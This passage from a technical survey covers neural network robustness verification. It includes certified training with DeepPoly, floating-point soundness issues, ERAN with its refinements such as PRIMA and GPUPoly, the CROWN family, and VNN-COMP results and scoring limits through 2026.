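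They explain this by two properties of the training loss, which training tries to reduce. With DeepPoly the loss is discontinuous, because the lower line switches between 0 and x when the input range passes the point where it is symmetric around 0. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give a minimal example of a network that computes max(0, x + w) + 1 for x in [−1, 1], with one adjustable weight w. If w is slightly negative, DeepPoly uses the line 0 and gets the correct lower bound of 1. If w is slightly positive, it uses the other line and the bound drops almost to 0, although the true minimum is still 1. Training follows the slope of the loss, and the slope on one side of such a jump gives no information about the other side.

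The second property is sensitivity, meaning that small changes in the weights change the loss in a complicated way. Sensitivity can hinder training even when a relaxation is continuous. Interval bounds are loose, but their loss is continuous and much less sensitive.

Balauca and colleagues reduced both problems by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. In one comparison, this raised certified accuracy with DeepPoly from 90.04% to 91.88%, just above the 91.23% from ordinary interval training. So the original prediction can hold, but only with a different training procedure.

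The leading methods at that time still used interval bounds. They often made these bounds tighter than is sound, to avoid restricting the network too much, and combined them with adversarial examples. The final certificates are still valid because a separate sound verifier checks the finished network. Progress has been smaller than individual papers suggested. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the older methods with properly tuned settings and found that the newer methods' advantage dropped significantly.

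The test problems have changed little since DeepZ. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a seven-layer convolutional network and certifies it on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 0.3, on CIFAR10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and on TinyImageNet, a somewhat harder collection, at 1/255. Much larger networks have been certified with a different method. *LipNeXt* (2026) builds networks with up to a billion parameters whose design limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. The certificate follows from that limit, so there is no need to relax each neuron, but it covers changes of bounded Euclidean length instead of an L∞ ball. Even with this method, scaling up with extra data improved ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

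### Rounding errors and deployed networks

DeepZ and DeepPoly guard against rounding errors by storing each coefficient as a tiny interval. They round its lower end down and its upper end up after every operation, so the exact value stays inside. DeepZ also adds error terms because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. For sigmoid and tanh, rounding can push one of DeepPoly's bounding lines across the curve when the input range is very narrow, and DeepPoly then uses a plain interval instead.

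Bak and colleagues report that the sound arithmetic that provides this protection takes four times as many operations in ERAN, the verifier that contains both methods. ERAN also uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is up to 16 times slower than 32-bit arithmetic on some graphics processors. Together, these make ERAN's arithmetic up to 64 times slower than unprotected 32-bit arithmetic.

A proof may still not cover the network that people run. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish the theoretical network, computed with exact real numbers, from the deployed one, whose results depend on number formats, hardware and the order of operations. For example, double precision cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, so computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right and rounding down gives 0. A verifier that does the subtraction first obtains the interval [1, 1], which contains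 the exact answer, 1, but excludes the 0 that a deployed program may compute.

Szász and colleagues proved that interval analysis and its variants can fail in this way. They also built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular number format or order of operations, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary from run to run, as it does on parallel hardware. Computing the bounds exactly would not help, because the verifier would still be analysing the theoretical network.

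These networks were constructed deliberately, so the result does not mean that certificates for ordinary networks are often wrong. It matters most when the network comes from someone who might want to deceive the verifier. One remedy is to run networks in fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have known limits. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates based on limits to how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

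### Checking the transformers automatically

A certificate also depends on the transformers' formulas being sound. Gagandeep Singh and colleagues proved this by hand for DeepPoly, and each new certifier normally needs its own proof. Researchers at Illinois, including Singh, have been automating this work. *ConstraintFlow* (Avaljot Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced an automatic soundness check for certifiers and a language for writing them in tens of lines, instead of the thousands in existing libraries.

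Proving a transformer sound is difficult because it must be sound for every possible network. Avaljot Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, handle this with a symbolic network, a small pattern of neurons with unspecified values and weights that stands for any part of a real network to which the transformer could apply. An automatic solver then looks for values that satisfy the bounds on the inputs but violate the new bounds on the output. If none exist, the transformer is sound. The method can check certifiers for networks with any number of layers, each with millions of parameters. It can also find errors, and is meant to catch mistakes like the misprinted half-width in the DeepZ paper.

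The running example is a simplified DeepPoly that always uses 0 as the lower line for an unstable ReLU. The check covers the mathematical rules over real numbers, but not rounding or the code of libraries such as ERAN, where a programming error could still produce a false proof. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) reduces this risk of programming errors by compiling ConstraintFlow specifications into operations on whole layers, since running them one neuron at a time would be far too slow. The resulting program comes directly from the checked rules, though its users still have to trust the compiler.

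## What became of them in ERAN and the verification competitions?

Vechev's group built DeepZ and DeepPoly into ERAN (the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks), an open-source verifier that also replaced AI2. ETH Zurich lists the two in ERAN's documentation as basic analyses, alongside slower methods that start from their bounds. ERAN accepts fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. It can certify robustness to changes in brightness and to geometric changes such as rotations and small shifts of individual pixels. If a proof fails, ERAN searches for a counterexample.

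### Tightening the bounds with solvers

RefineZono uses an optimisation solver to tighten DeepZ's ranges, and RefinePoly does the same for DeepPoly's. For a chosen neuron, the solver looks for the lowest and highest input that the constraints on earlier layers allow. A linear program encloses each earlier ReLU in its triangle, while a mixed-integer program represents it exactly but takes longer. A narrower range helps in later layers because it either shows that the neuron is stable or makes its triangle smaller.

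In the small example network, the neuron x7 has a true range of [0, 2], but DeepPoly computes [0, 3]. A linear program cannot improve on this, because at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 the triangles allow x5 and x6 to be 1.5 each. A mixed-integer program finds the true maximum of 2. ERAN gives the solver one second per problem by default, so ERAN's results depend partly on processor speed.

ERAN can also give the solver an exact encoding of the whole network, which makes it a complete verifier. The bounds from DeepZ or DeepPoly reduce the number of yes-or-no variables in this encoding, since a neuron they show to be stable needs none. ETH Zurich reports average times of 1.1 to 111 seconds, depending on the property, for ERAN on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. According to Bak and colleagues, the original runs on these properties took from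 seconds to days, and some never finished. Faster computers may account for part of the improvement.

### PRIMA and GPUPoly

PRIMA bounds small groups of neurons jointly. In the example network, the separate upper lines for x5 and x6 add up to

x5 + x6 ≤ ½x3 + ½x4 + 2 = x1 + 2,

which allows a sum of 3. A joint bound can be lower by 1 everywhere:

x5 + x6 ≤ ½x3 + ½x4 + 1 = x1 + 1.

The bound x5 + x6 ≤ x1 + 1 is valid because x5 + x6 is a convex function of the two pixels. Any linear function that is at least as large at all four corners of the input square is then at least as large everywhere inside it. The sum is 2 at the two corners with x1 = 1 and 0 at the two with x1 = −1, and x1 + 1 takes exactly these values. Since the sum reaches 2, the new maximum of 2 is the true one.

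Bounding each neuron with a separate line cannot achieve this. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both x3 and x4 are 1, and any valid upper line for a ReLU on [−2, 2] is at least 1.5 there. Each neuron can reach 1.5 by averaging between its extremes, but x3 and x4 cannot both be at their maximum of 2 at once, and only a joint constraint can express that. PRIMA uses such joint constraints to get past the convex relaxation barrier.

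ERAN passes the solver PRIMA's constraints, which usually cover groups of three neurons, and sometimes also encodes the last layers exactly. The table shows some of ETH Zurich's results on the first 1,000 test images. The upper limit is the number of images that could still be robust.

| Network | Training | ε | Correctly classified | Upper limit | Proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
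| MNIST 6×100 | ordinary | 0.026 | 960 | 842 | 510 | 159 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 929 | 804 | 775 | 15 s |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | PGD | 2/255 | 631 | 613 | 483 | 176 s |
| CIFAR10 ResNet | certifiable | 8/255 | 289 | 253 | 249 | 64 s |

PRIMA leaves almost no images undecided on the two networks with certifiable training. By contrast, it leaves 332 undecided on the first network, which has only 510 neurons. Size is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, and Brix and colleagues still listed small networks with little regularisation among the field's unsolved problems.

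GPUPoly speeds up DeepPoly's analysis by running it on graphics processors (GPUs). Back-substitution for a whole layer consists largely of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. ERAN can use GPUPoly alone or as the first stage of PRIMA. The repository supplies pretrained networks of up to 967,000 neurons, about eleven times as many as the largest network in the DeepZ and DeepPoly papers.

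### CROWN and its successors

Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and co-authors arrived at DeepPoly's bounds independently and published them as CROWN at NeurIPS in late 2018, shortly before DeepPoly appeared at POPL. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, by Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), includes the CROWN team's own description of the two methods as concurrent. Most of the later progress on these bounds in the competitions came from CROWN's successors.

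The first of these, α-CROWN, replaces DeepPoly's fixed choice between the lower lines 0 and x with lines whose slopes α are each adjustable between 0 and 1. It uses gradient ascent, repeatedly moving the slopes in the direction that raises the final bound. The bound is sound at every step, so the search can stop at any time.

In the example network, let α₅, α₆ and α₉ be the lower slopes at x5, x6 and x9. Back-substitution then gives

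x11 − x12 ≥ 1 − 2α₉ · max(α₅, α₆).

With all three slopes at 1, the bound is −1 and the proof fails, as it did after the unlucky tie-break. DeepZ's slopes of ½, ½ and ¾ give a bound of 0.25. Gradient ascent lowers the slopes and raises the bound towards its best value, 1.

α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes behind the ranges of earlier neurons at the same time. Bak and colleagues report that its bounds can then be tighter than those of a typical linear-programming verifier. It still encloses each ReLU separately, however, so the relaxation barrier applies.

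Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting a query into cases. Suppose we want to prove that x7 is at most 2. If x3 is negative, x5 is zero and x7 equals x6, which is at most 2. If x3 is positive, the upper bound is still 3, so the verifier splits this case on the sign of x4. If x4 is positive, x7 equals 2x1, and if x4 is negative, x7 equals x1 + x2. Both are at most 2, so three cases complete the proof. In a large network the cases multiply quickly, so verifiers need good rules for choosing which neuron to split.

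Each split also adds a constraint, which ordinary back-substitution cannot use. When x3 is positive, x5 = x3 = x1 + x2. Substituting the pixel ranges gives a lower bound of −2, although the split guarantees that x5 is at least 0. β-CROWN corrects this by subtracting βx3 from the quantity being bounded, with β at least 0. Since x3 is not negative in this case, the subtraction cannot raise the quantity, so any lower bound on the result also holds for the original. With β = 1, x5 − x3 is zero everywhere, so the bound rises from −2 to 0.

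β-CROWN adjusts these multipliers by gradient ascent along with the slopes. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines both methods and bounds many cases at once on a GPU, without calling a linear-programming solver for each one. Later versions add cutting planes, which are further constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values.

### The competitions from 2020 to 2022

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared such tools every year since 2020. A benchmark is a set of related queries, each with a time limit. A tool gets ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for a timeout, and a large penalty for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, then add up each tool's scores across the benchmarks.

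The first competition had no winner. Eight teams, including ERAN's, ran their tools on their own computers. These had between 4 and 40 processors, so the running times were not comparable. From 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost.

α,β-CROWN won in 2021 with about 779 points, ahead of VeriNet from Imperial College London. ERAN and Oxford's OVAL shared third place because their order depended on how the organisers counted start-up time. ERAN needed 3.7 seconds to start on ordinary processors and 7.1 seconds with a GPU. With a single correction for all its runs, it scored 581.1 against OVAL's 582.0. With a separate correction for each mode, it scored 643.4 against 581.8.

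ERAN and the winner each found 177 counterexamples, but the winner proved 589 properties and ERAN proved 479. On the residual networks, ERAN proved 43 properties, compared with an estimated 32 for plain DeepPoly bounds and 58 for α,β-CROWN. ERAN's team told the organisers that the tool needed both a strong GPU and strong CPUs, and that the rented machine did not have both.

Marabou, a competitor that grew out of Reluplex and came fifth, also used DeepPoly's analysis to narrow the neurons' ranges before its exact search. VeriNet's success is harder to attribute to tight relaxations, because it used parallel upper and lower lines, as DeepZ does. Debona, a version of VeriNet with independent upper and lower lines, solved about as many queries as VeriNet on two benchmarks of small MNIST networks, though it scored much lower on one of them. Debona came sixth in large part because it entered only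 four benchmarks.

The ETH group entered a new verifier, MN-BaB, in the 2022 competition. It combines PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints with branch and bound, computing the constraints on CPUs and running DeepPoly's bound propagation on a GPU. Like β-CROWN, MN-BaB multiplies each additional constraint by a non-negative number and adds the result to the expression being bounded. It can therefore use multi-neuron constraints in every case without solving a new linear program each time, which avoids much of the solver work that slowed ERAN.

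MN-BaB came second among eleven tools, with 1017.5 points to α,β-CROWN's 1274.9. Each found 227 counterexamples, but MN-BaB proved 585 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 723. In their review of the competition's first three years, Brix and colleagues note that both tools used constraints linking several neurons, an idea that ERAN had introduced there in 2021.

### From 2023 to 2026

No ETH team entered in 2023, when α,β-CROWN won ahead of Marabou and PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that Marabou and nnenum, another competitor, used DeepPoly-style bounds that year. No ETH team entered in 2025 either, and α,β-CROWN won ahead of NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification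 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

The results for 2026 come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won once more, with 2344.0 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track, and ETH again had no entry. At least four of the first six tools, however, still use zonotopes:

| Place | Tool | Score | Use of zonotopes |
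|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | vibecheck | 2278.6 | one of several analyses, with α-CROWN-style slopes and branch and bound |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | the main domain, in several variants |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | a preliminary filter in one of its approximations |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | the main domain, with splitting of inputs and neurons |

Two researchers at Stony Brook University made vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, with no recorded wrong answers. PyRAT's developers used zonotopes for a new kind of property that relates several inputs or networks to one another. Zonotopes suit this task because their shared noise symbols record what two computations have in common.

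Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple in the same competition. It runs a PGD attack, then tries CROWN and finally α-CROWN, without any splitting.

| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 1,007 | 1,182 |
| Proofs | 544 | 1,982 |
| Total solved | 1,551 | 3,164 |
| Wrong answers | 14 | 1 |

SuperSimple solved 46% of the queries, but about two thirds of its successes came from the attack. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. DeepPoly alone would presumably find even fewer proofs, since SuperSimple also optimises the slopes. However, the comparison somewhat understates what the bounds can do, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and has results for only 17 of the 24 benchmarks, and many benchmark authors choose queries that simple methods cannot settle.

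### What the rankings do not measure

A tool's rank depends on tuning as well as method. The best tools contain several strategies with many settings, and Brix and colleagues explain that teams could adjust these for each benchmark and, in practice, for each network. Someone using the same tool on a new network may not find equally good settings. The total score also favours tools that support every benchmark over specialised ones.

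Participants propose many of the competition's benchmarks and vote on which ones count towards the main ranking. In 2026, one benchmark drew 60 queries from networks with certifiable training, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. Such a selection tests the limits of complete verification but gives little indication of how often a fast analysis would suffice on ordinary images.

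In 2023 the organisers dropped the bonus for fast answers, so a proof that takes a second scores the same as one that takes five minutes. The tool also restarts for each query. In practice, someone checking thousands of images on one network might prefer a quick analysis that stops early on hard cases, which is the use DeepZ and DeepPoly are best suited to.

The score also does not reward protection against rounding errors. Even ERAN's guarantee against these errors did not cover its external solver. Brix and colleagues judged in 2023 that few or none of the submitted tools were sound for floating-point arithmetic.

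Rounding can affect the ranking. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. As a compromise for 2026, the organisers decided to give full points to a counterexample that misses the output condition by at most 0.0001, but not to count it as evidence against another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to the same query and both receive full points.

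Finally, the organisers do not check the proofs. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer acknowledges that its claims of safety are unsound. Under the strict rules of 2025, the organisers recorded 55 wrong answers from SobolBox but still credited it with proving 1,122 properties, more than PyRAT's 1,074. Many of the other properties may well be true, even though SobolBox did not prove them.
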